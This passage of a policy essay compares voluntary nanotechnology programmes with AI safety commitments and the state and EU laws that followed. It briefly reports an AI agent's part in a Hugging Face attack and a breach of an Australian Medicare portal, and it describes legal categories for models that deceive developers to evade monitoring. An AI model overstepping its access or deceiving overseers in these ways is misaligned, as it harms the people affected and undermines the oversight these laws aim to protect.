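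The best evidence that a commitment mattered is the pause of 7 August. As soon as OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its framework, it stopped the work that lacked the safeguards required at that level. It formally placed Astra at that level more than three weeks later. A company following its framework would act this way. However, OpenAI had discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack only 18 days before the pause, and a company without any framework might well have done the same.

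However, Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training in the summer even though it had weakened its promise in February, so a strict written promise was apparently not necessary for a pause. Its pause was narrower than OpenAI's in September.

OpenAI seems to have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it led the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, though one index is only a rough guide to who leads. Google announced its own new flagship on 30 September. Under the rule Anthropic adopted in February, a company without a significant lead could have carried on.

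## Did voluntary nanotechnology programmes lead to binding rules or delay them?

A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, but a binding rule stays in force until a government changes it. Even a weak voluntary programme may therefore be worth having if it helps governments write binding rules, and a fairly good one may do harm if it delays them.

A voluntary programme helps bring about binding rules if it produces data, definitions or methods that lawmakers later use, but delays them if the regulator spends years on it without using the powers it already has.

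If a voluntary programme led to binding rules, those rules should contain material from it, preferably material that the regulator couldn't easily have found elsewhere. If the programme delayed them, the regulator should have had usable powers that it didn't use, and governments that skipped the voluntary stage should have regulated sooner. A programme can do both, because a regulator can lose several years and still learn something.

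### Eleven and a half years in the United States

EPA held its first public meeting on nanomaterials on 23 June 2005, then asked an advisory committee for a plan. Denison, who represented Environmental Defense on the working group, recalled that the group proposed a voluntary programme to run while EPA drafted compulsory reporting rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US chemicals law. Companies would have six to twelve months to join the programme, and three months after joining to send in their data. Section 8(a) of the Act lets EPA require companies to report on the chemicals they make, and section 8(d) covers unpublished health and safety studies.

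The group expected the threat of these rules to encourage companies to volunteer, and EPA told the group in 2005 that work on them had already begun. But in a new plan published in July 2007, EPA noted only that it had the power to issue such rules, and Denison found no sign that anyone was drafting them.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First public meeting | 23 June 2005 | – |
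| Advisory committee's proposal | November 2005 | 5 months |
| EPA's new draft plan | 12 July 2007 | 20 months |
| NMSP opens | 28 January 2008 | 6 months |
| EPA says it will consider compulsory reporting | January 2009 | 12 months |
| NMSP ends | December 2009 | 11 months |
| EPA proposes a reporting rule | 6 April 2015 | 5 years 4 months |
| EPA publishes the final rule | 12 January 2017 | 21 months |
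| Rule takes effect | 14 August 2017 | 7 months |
| First reports due | August 2018 | 12 months |

About eleven and a half years passed between the first meeting and the final rule. EPA spent two years and seven months of that time preparing the NMSP and nearly two years running it. The remaining seven years came after the programme had closed, so the NMSP can directly account for at most about 40% of the total time.

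Much of the later delay happened at the White House. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes Reporting Requirements for Nanoscale Materials* attributes a "considerable delay" to a long review by the Office of Management and Budget, which checks proposed regulations before agencies publish them. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) also mentions the Office's scrutiny, along with an "outpouring" of public comment. Both documents come from law firms that advise companies on chemicals rules.

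EPA did use some of its powers during these years. It had to review any new chemical before a company could sell it. By 2015 it had reviewed more than 170 nanomaterials and acted to control people's exposure to them. But in January 2008, the month the NMSP opened, EPA confirmed that a nanoscale version of a chemical already on its list was not a new chemical if it had the same molecular identity. A company could therefore sell titanium dioxide in much smaller particles without a new review. Denison had objected to the draft policy, pointing out that EPA did distinguish between crystal forms of titanium dioxide.

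For these existing chemicals, section 8(a) was the obvious way to find out what was on the market, but EPA left it unused. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Issues New Reporting Rule for Nanoscale Materials* (2017) described the 2017 rule as EPA's first use of the Act to require companies to submit health and safety data on nanomaterials. That description fits existing chemicals but not new ones, because EPA had already ordered rat studies from makers of carbon nanotubes, which it classed as new chemicals.

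### What the NMSP contributed to the 2017 rule

The final rule, EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), required companies to report once on each nanomaterial they made or processed. They had to give its chemical identity, the amount produced, how they made and used it, how people might be exposed to it, and any health and safety information they already had. A company planning a new material had to report 135 days before starting production or, if it decided to make the material later than that, within 30 days of the decision. It did not have to wait for EPA's approval.

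EPA's 2017 rule did not require any new tests, even though the agency had said in January 2009 that it would consider compulsory testing under section 4 of the Act because so few companies had volunteered for the in-depth track. The rule was therefore close to a compulsory version of the NMSP's basic track. It also exempted companies with annual sales below $11 million, although many nanotube makers were small.

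The NMSP influenced the rule. In the proposed version, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2015), EPA said it wanted to fill gaps the NMSP had revealed, and cited the programme's low coverage of the market. EPA planned to ask for the same information as the NMSP had, on a slightly modified version of its form.

EPA also used NMSP data to decide which companies to exempt. Its usual exemption covers a company with sales under $40 million if it makes no more than 100,000 pounds of any one substance a year at a single site. EPA had reviewed over 200 nanomaterials through the NMSP and its new-chemicals programme together, and at least 170 had a reported or estimated volume below 22,000 pounds. The usual exemption would therefore have excused many companies that were not otherwise small, so EPA dropped the volume test and looked only at sales.

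These contributions were real, but EPA could probably have managed without most of them. It had modelled the NMSP form on an existing one for new chemicals. In September 2007, before the NMSP opened, Denison listed seven kinds of information that a compulsory rule should cover. He took them from the text of the Act, and the 2017 rule covers much the same information.

EPA took some of the rule's definitions from other sources. Its definition of a particle came from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary technical standards. EPA also excluded substances containing less than 1% nanoscale particles by weight, a threshold it took from a workplace safety rule that companies already followed when they wrote safety data sheets.

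A harder problem was deciding when two versions of the same nanomaterial needed separate reports. The NMSP could rely on examples, but a company that may face penalties needs to know whether a rule applies to it. EPA settled on a test with three conditions:

- the company had changed its process in order to change the material's size or properties;
- the average particle size had changed by more than seven standard deviations, a measure of how much repeated measurements vary;
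- at least one of four properties relevant to health and safety, such as surface area per gram, had changed by more than seven standard deviations.

In EPA's example, a powder has a surface area of 50 square metres per gram with a standard deviation of 5. Seven standard deviations are 35, so the surface area would have to rise to about 85 to meet the third condition. A different coating or a deliberately different shape also required a separate report. EPA did not refer to the NMSP when it explained this test.

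The programme was probably most useful to EPA as evidence that asking companies for information hadn't worked. Commenters argued that the rule would duplicate the NMSP, particularly for silica and carbon black, whose makers had submitted a lot of health and safety information. EPA replied that the makers' submissions gave an overview of the whole industry but no information on individual nanomaterials. It did not, however, require companies to resubmit anything they had already provided.

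### Did other governments start with a voluntary scheme?

France seems to have gone straight to compulsory reporting, without first running a national voluntary scheme like the NMSP. Its parliament committed to the idea in a 2009 environmental law and created the duty in a 2010 law. Since 2013, companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form have had to declare it annually. Because the declaration was itself a way to gather information, the government could require it without first knowing which materials were on the market or how dangerous they were.

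The European Union adopted a new cosmetics regulation in November 2009, and most of it applied from July 2013. Companies must put the word "nano" after the name of any nanomaterial in the list of ingredients. They must also notify the European Commission about many products containing nanomaterials six months before selling them. No voluntary reporting scheme for cosmetics came before the regulation. The Commission's 2008 code of conduct dealt with research, so it did little to test product labelling.

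The EU took much longer to regulate nanomaterials in general. Its main chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007 and requires companies to register the chemicals they make or import and to supply safety data. In January 2009, EPA reported that the Commission had decided REACH already covered nanomaterials and would consider whether they needed specific requirements. Specific requirements did not apply until January 2020, eleven years later. Companies must now describe each nanoscale form of a registered substance and show that it is safe to use. A voluntary reporting scheme can't have caused this delay, because the EU didn't have one.

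The REACH amendments do contain a clear example of soft law becoming binding law. They adopted the core of a nanomaterial definition that the Commission had issued as a non-binding recommendation in 2011. But government officials wrote that recommendation, so its adoption did not depend on companies volunteering for anything.

| Government | Voluntary reporting first? | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|
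| United States | Yes, 2008–2009 | One-time reports, 2017 |
| France | No comparable scheme | Annual declaration, 2013 |
| EU (cosmetics) | No | Labels and notification, 2013 |
| EU (chemicals in general) | No EU-wide scheme | Safety data on nanoscale forms, 2020 |
| Denmark | Yes, a survey by 2007 | Register of consumer products, 2014 |
| Canada | No, planned a compulsory survey | One-time survey, 2015 |
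| Britain | Yes, from 2006 | No national reporting law of its own |

The two earliest rules came from governments that had skipped the voluntary stage, as we would expect if voluntary programmes delay binding rules, but so did the latest rule. The dates are also only roughly comparable because the rules require different things. Requiring a word on a label takes much less time than rewriting the safety data requirements for an entire chemicals law.

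Britain's experience counts against the idea that a failed voluntary scheme naturally leads to a compulsory one. According to Denison, the British government already anticipated a need for "compulsory measures" in 2007, after nine months of low participation. However, it never introduced a national reporting law.

### A method that spread but stayed voluntary

The framework written by DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense influenced later documents more than most of the voluntary measures did. The law professor Timothy Malloy writes in *Soft Law and Nanotechnology* that one of its three goals was to provide a practical model for government policy. In 2011, four years after the framework appeared, the international standards body ISO drew heavily on it in a technical report on evaluating the risks of nanomaterials, ISO/TR 13121.

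But the result was still voluntary. An ISO technical report offers information and guidance, so it is weaker than even an ISO standard that companies can be certified as meeting. ISO's work can end up in binding law, as its definition of a particle did when EPA used it. The framework's six steps did not become binding in the United States, where the 2017 rule required companies to report what precautions they took but did not specify how to assess a risk.

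### What soft law is for

Malloy argues that it makes more sense to judge soft law by its function than by its form. He describes four functions, and a programme may have more than one:

- *Precursive*: it prepares the way for binding law, by collecting information or by trying out a method. The NMSP and its British counterpart were attempts at this, and so in part was the Nano Risk Framework.
- *Normative*: it changes what people in an industry regard as acceptable behaviour, as the Responsible NanoCode tried to do.
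- *Directive*: it offers a benefit, such as a certificate, that a company loses if it stops meeting the standard. CENARIOS worked this way.
- *Complementary*: it helps people to follow a law that already exists, for instance through official guidance or training.

Malloy calls a programme precursive only if its designers expect it to contribute to later law. That expectation can affect how companies respond. He points out that businesses usually have strong reasons to keep information about their operations private, and sometimes to avoid producing health and safety data at all. The poor results of the American and British schemes therefore do not surprise him.

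He is more hopeful about trying out methods because, unlike a market survey, this doesn't need many participants. Regulators often base a standard on an industry's best practice, and a few companies can show that a practice is feasible and works. The same may be true of AI safety frameworks, since a legislature needs only a few good examples to copy.

Malloy also suggests that voluntary schemes may be a necessary political step, even when they collect little information. Extending regulation to a new area takes money and political support, so regulators may first have to prove to themselves and others that "the softer route was unproductive". This fits how EPA later used the NMSP's results. But anyone who prefers voluntary measures can use this argument to present any failure as progress. It also doesn't explain why the proof had to take so long. EPA had learned most of what it would learn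 about participation by January 2009, and Britain's scheme had produced a similar result before the NMSP opened.

Waiting for binding rules would do less harm if voluntary programmes made companies much safer in the meantime. Malloy cites a review of studies on voluntary environmental programmes, which found that companies improved more with outside certification than when they monitored themselves. But even companies in the certified programmes did only marginally better on average than companies that had not joined any programme.

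### Was there enough information to regulate?

The argument over delay began before the NMSP did. In his September 2007 comments, Denison complained that nearly two years had passed since the advisory committee's proposal, and that hundreds of consumer products containing nanomaterials had reached the market in that time. He had supported a voluntary programme in 2005 because it was to be brief and EPA was to draft regulations alongside it. Without those conditions, he withdrew his support for the basic track and called for mandatory reporting.

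Denison wanted EPA to start voluntary work on measuring exposure and training workers straight away, because that work didn't depend on the results of reporting. If EPA insisted on a basic track too, he thought it should last a few months at most and should not delay the rules. Otherwise, he argued, companies would "hang back and wait to see who will go first". EPA later set a six-month target for submissions, which met one of his objections, but it did not draft rules at the same time.

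Defenders of voluntary programmes, including Marchant and Abbott, argued that nobody knew enough to regulate. Malloy (2011), in *Nanotechnology Regulation*, answered that this argument relies on equating regulation with setting a safe limit on exposure. Such limits need a lot of data, but other kinds of regulation need much less. A government can require companies to hand over information, as US law does with producers of hazardous waste, or to write and follow a risk management plan, as the Clean Air Act does for certain facilities. Malloy proposed starting with rules like these and moving to numerical limits as the science improved.

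The 2017 rule supports him on this point. EPA said it was not assuming nanomaterials were harmful, and it needed no toxicity data to justify requiring companies to report what they made. France had introduced a similar requirement four years earlier. Missing data was a good reason to hold off on exposure limits in 2005, but not on reporting requirements.

But the same history gives some reason to doubt Malloy's confidence in regulators. He argued that agencies were well suited to collecting information if they had adequate funding, yet EPA took until 2017 to issue a rule to collect it. EPA also had difficulty deciding what counted as a nanomaterial. Between the proposal and the final rule, it changed its definition of the substances covered and dropped its plan to exempt zinc oxide and nanoscale clays, because it decided it had relied too heavily on limited information about them.

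### How much time did the NMSP cost?

By a rough estimate, running the voluntary programme first delayed the binding rule by about three years. EPA said in January 2009 that it would consider compulsory reporting, and it issued the final rule eight years later. If it had started work on a rule in November 2005, when the advisory committee delivered its proposal, and had taken just as long, it would have finished in late 2013.

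This assumes that an earlier start would have led to the same process, which is far from certain. With less science to draw on, EPA might have taken even longer to write its definitions, and it would have had less evidence to answer companies' objections. Several commenters on the 2015 proposal argued that the Act did not let EPA treat different particle sizes of one chemical separately, or demand details such as how companies managed risks. EPA rejected these arguments, but its position would have been weaker if companies could still have said that it could get the information just by asking.

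Politics could have changed the dates in either direction. The Center for Progressive Reform thought EPA under President George W. Bush might have been content to wait for more volunteers. If so, dropping the NMSP would not have produced a rule before 2009, and the agency might have done less. EPA published the final rule eight days before President Trump first took office. A few more weeks of review in 2016 might have left the decision to his administration, which wanted fewer regulations. The rule took effect three months later than planned, on the day EPA issued its final guidance, according to *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule* (2018).

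Canada offers the closest comparison. It was already preparing a compulsory survey in January 2009, the same month that EPA said it would consider compulsory reporting. It did not issue the survey until July 2015, three months after EPA proposed its rule and only 18 months before EPA made the rule final. Canada is only one case and may have been slow for its own reasons, but its experience suggests that the NMSP was not the main reason the US rule took until 2017.

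## Are AI commitments turning into binding rules?

The first binding rules for AI came much sooner. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only 19 months earlier, at Seoul, the main American developers had promised to publish one.

California's lawmakers acknowledged in the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but noted that not all of them told the public enough. New York's legislature gave almost the same reason in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The nanotechnology record contains no evidence this strong that voluntary measures lead to law. EPA could probably have written its 2017 rule without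 the NMSP, but a legislature would have found it harder to require safety frameworks if no company had ever written one.

### What has become law

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. California's governor described the state's law, SB 53, as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the other two copied much of it. In all three, the main duties apply to a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

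The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Article 55 requires developers of such models to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did, still has to obey the Act.

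| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU AI Act and code, from 2 August 2025 | California SB 53, from 1 January 2026 | New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Promised by February 2025 | Code signatories give it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where needed | Required | Required | Required from 1 January 2028 |
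| Following it | Promised | Code signatories agree to; the Act separately requires all covered developers to reduce systemic risks | Required | Required | Required from 1 January 2028 |
| Reporting incidents | No specific promise | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
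| Outside audit | Companies explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | The code calls for outside testing of models, with exceptions, but no yearly audit of compliance | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| Penalties | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

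The American laws omit the most demanding Seoul promise, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't control. They bind a company to it only if the company writes it into its own framework. New York nearly went further. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The governor then negotiated changes, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that California's wording replaced much of the text. An earlier amendment had removed a requirement for outside audits. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's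 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

EPA's 2017 rule had likewise left out the new tests that the NMSP asked for. For both technologies, lawmakers first made binding the promises that were least burdensome for companies.

### Which incidents must companies report?

The deadlines for reporting incidents look strict, but they apply to few incidents. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

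- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

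OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal caused no known deaths or injuries, and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. California's SB 53 would apparently have required a report only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes. New York and Illinois shortened the reporting deadline but kept California's definition, so their laws have the same gap.

The public may also learn little from the reports that companies do file. All three states exempt these reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California. Companies must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, so officials will find out about some models that never get a system card.

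### Who checks?

The law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework. California relies partly on employees to report violations, and it bars developers from punishing staff who work on severe risks for telling the attorney general that the developer has broken the law. These staff are among the few people who might know why managers approved a release. New York's act has no such protection of its own.

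The Illinois General Assembly added an audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

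This is far more than any nanotechnology programme required, but the auditor checks compliance with a framework whose contents the company still decides. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as Bühler Partec presumably did for CENARIOS. New York and Illinois have a better way to fund their own regulators. They charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, and no company can choose its regulator or stop paying.

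The penalties give companies only a weak reason to comply. The smallest companies that these laws cover have revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, which is more than California's maximum fine for one violation. Several violations would cost more, and bad publicity might cost more still. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

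### How to weaken a framework and still comply

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and the attorney general can sue a company that violates its own. This makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable, which is the most important legal change in any of these state laws. The act lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including capability thresholds and safeguards, but it doesn't say where the thresholds should be or how well the safeguards must work.

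Suppose a company's framework says that it will not release a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon unless outside testers have spent 100 hours trying, and failing, to get past its safeguards. It builds a model with this ability, and the testers get through in 20 hours. If the company releases the model anyway, it violates SB 53. But it has another option:

1. It changes the framework to say that safeguards must reduce the risk to a level its chief executive considers acceptable.
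2. The chief executive decides that the existing safeguards are good enough.
3. The company releases the model with the report that SB 53 requires, summarising the risk assessment, its results and the part that outside testers played.
4. Within 30 days of changing the framework, it publishes the new version with a justification, such as that a competitor has released a similar model.

On a literal reading, the company has complied at every step. The act requires a justification, but not necessarily a good one, and the change can take effect immediately. The model could apparently be on sale for several weeks before the public sees the rule under which the company released it. Illinois' audit might not help, since the auditor would check the company against the amended framework.

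SB 53 prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance. If the company redacts part of a document, it must generally describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. If its framework required board approval for changes, it would need that approval, but it could have left that requirement out. The law therefore makes it riskier to break a promise secretly, but a company can still weaken one openly with few legal consequences.

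Less than eight weeks after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove its pledge to pause. The act does not forbid companies from dropping such pledges.

The EU gives companies less discretion. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks regardless of what their frameworks say, so rewriting a framework doesn't remove the duty. The European Commission can also evaluate a model and, if necessary, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. The code still lets companies propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but a regulator can reject them. New York's regulator will have less power. It may issue rules to implement the act and consider extra reporting and publication requirements, so it could demand more information without a new statute.

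### Voluntary promises as a reason to wait

The history so far fits the view that voluntary commitments prepare the way for law, but some officials have also used them to put off questions about legislation. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had just written a report on AI safety for the summit, welcomed the agreements but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

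The US government went further in June 2026, when the president ordered a voluntary system under which officials could examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In August, the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the resulting rulebook was not public and that smaller developers were unhappy about this.

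On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, were not among them. The accord is a single page and asks each company for four layers of control:

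- monitoring during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and attempts by models to enter systems they shouldn't;
- an internal team to make sure that the monitoring works and to fix problems;
- an external auditor to assess the controls independently;
- an independent committee of the board to review the audit reports and see that the company acts on them.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The firm notes that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation in favour of this approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also said at the signing that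 the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

The accord has had some follow-up. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. It is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. On 3 December, officials met the signatories to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date.

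If the companies meet these dates, their auditors will be in place a year before Illinois requires any. That would be useful, especially because auditors under the accord are supposed to judge whether the controls work, while the Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company followed its own procedures. But in Illinois the company must publish the auditor's findings and can be fined if it skips the audit. Under the accord, the reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and a signatory that missed the December deadline would break a promise to the president but would not break the law.

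The accord is still weak evidence that voluntary promises delay legislation, because the administration was trying to stop state AI laws at least nine months before anyone signed it. The administration already disliked regulation and seems to have used the accord as an alternative. Without the accord, there would probably still be no federal law.

### Attempts to override the states

The more serious threat to the state laws is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March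 2026, the White House asked Congress to replace state laws with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The proposal would not create a new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

None of these measures is a federal statute, so SB 53 remains in force. But pressure from Washington may already have prevented one law like it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

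Colorado is a less certain case. According to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the state's governor signed a weaker replacement for its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may have influenced the change, but the timing doesn't prove it.

In Congress, the main proposal comes from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A letter from 203 state lawmakers also opposed the three-year override. The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk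 transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that federal law sets a minimum and stronger state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The Democrats' majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a federal law in 2027 would need either Trump's signature or substantial Republican support.

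### What the companies want

Some AI companies support binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, including its audits, according to the Daily Herald. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as reported in Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI signed the voluntary accord 20 days later, which is consistent with supporting mandatory rules.

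The usual argument for national rules is that fifty different state laws would be expensive to follow. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said states may define the same product differently and the costs would fall hardest on small businesses. The concern is reasonable, but so far the three frontier laws differ little and exempt smaller developers from most duties. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that Congress could make the rules consistent by matching the strongest state protections.

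Critics suspect that large developers favour rules that suit them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulation that would create an anti-competitive "moat". A law requiring a safety framework costs little for a company that already has one, while a new competitor has to hire people to write and run one. A national law could also free OpenAI from stricter state laws. The private meetings in Washington make the suspicion easier to believe.

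The state laws offer limited support for this theory. The $500 million threshold spares start-ups most of the burden, so the laws do little to keep new companies out. It would also be odd for a company that wants to avoid scrutiny to support outside audits, although it risks little when it writes the standard that the auditor will apply. Even if OpenAI is acting in its own interest, the rules aren't necessarily bad, since a law that forced its competitors to meet the standards it already follows could benefit both OpenAI and the public. A better test would be whether OpenAI supports a federal law that lets states go further, or one that sets risk limits OpenAI didn't choose.

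### Two years or nine and a half?

| First voluntary step | First binding duty | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 21 July 2023 | EU duties for general-purpose models, 2 August 2025 | 2 years |
| White House commitments, 21 July 2023 | California SB 53, 1 January 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| White House commitments, 21 July 2023 | US federal law on frontier safety frameworks | None by early December 2026 (3 years 4 months) |
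| NMSP opens, 28 January 2008 | EPA's reporting rule takes effect, 14 August 2017 | 9½ years |

AI companies faced a binding duty about seven years sooner than companies that made existing nanomaterials, so a voluntary stage needn't last a decade. California, New York and Illinois all legislated despite AI companies' voluntary commitments.

But the shorter interval doesn't show that the commitments sped up the law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House commitments. California's legislature could also write a new law, and passed SB 53 within nine months of its introduction, while EPA had to fit its rule into an existing act and get White House approval. At the federal level, there is no AI rule yet to compare with EPA's. The nanotechnology figure also leaves out the binding orders that EPA was already imposing on makers of carbon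 nanotubes in 2008.

The duties also differ in difficulty. EPA had to decide when two powders were different enough to need separate reports. California could require a document that leading developers had already published, and it let them decide its contents. Outside checks on whether developers follow that document will not become compulsory until Illinois' audits begin in January 2028, nearly four and a half years after the White House commitments.

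## Where does the comparison break down?

Binding rules for AI arrived about seven years sooner than those for existing nanomaterials, so the nanotechnology record was a poor guide to how long a voluntary stage would last. It may be unreliable in other ways too, because the two technologies differ in who makes them, how people test them, how quickly they change and what harm they could do.

### Few developers, many users

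Nanomaterial companies mostly sell to other manufacturers. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues, 2009) follows titanium dioxide nanoparticles from a chemical company to a tile maker, a builder and a household that drills into the tiles. Businesses along the way can find new uses for the material, and one material can end up in solar cells, airport sensors and screens. Rafols and colleagues concluded that governments could not control where such a technology went. They thought control was easier to imagine where the companies were few and easy to identify.

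A small number of firms develop frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the law can reach them without a massive increase in government capacity. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that statutes cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

Governments don't need a voluntary programme to find out who the frontier AI developers are. This difference from nanotechnology weakens the lesson about low participation, but it also removes one of the better reasons for starting with a voluntary programme.

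The difference disappears further down the supply chain, where thousands of businesses build products on AI models and anyone can modify an open-weight model. A voluntary code for those businesses would probably have the same problem as the NMSP, because the companies are scattered and unsure whether the code is meant for them.

### Measuring a powder and testing a model

AI models are harder to evaluate than nanomaterials. Experts disagreed about which properties of nanomaterials mattered, but the disagreement about AI is deeper. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), people dispute what an AI evaluation should measure more than they dispute the outcomes of a clinical trial or the standards for a safe aircraft. AI results are also harder to reproduce. A laboratory can measure a powder's surface area and expect much the same answer a month later, but a model's behaviour depends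 on the instructions and tools it receives, and it may change when the model detects a test.

Disclosure would achieve less for AI than for nanomaterials. EPA could have learned much of what it needed to know about nanotubes from good toxicity studies, but a regulator may not be able to tell how a model will behave in use even from complete test results. Verification therefore matters more for AI, because outsiders would need to watch what happens after release as well as read the results.

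Models are also easier to copy than nanomaterials. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found that governments have much more trouble controlling software and knowledge than physical things. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for years, but determined users got it anyway, and the deliberately weak versions that companies made for export left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. A factory can stop making a nanotube, but a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so a voluntary promise about what to do before release matters more.

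### Three years is a long time in AI

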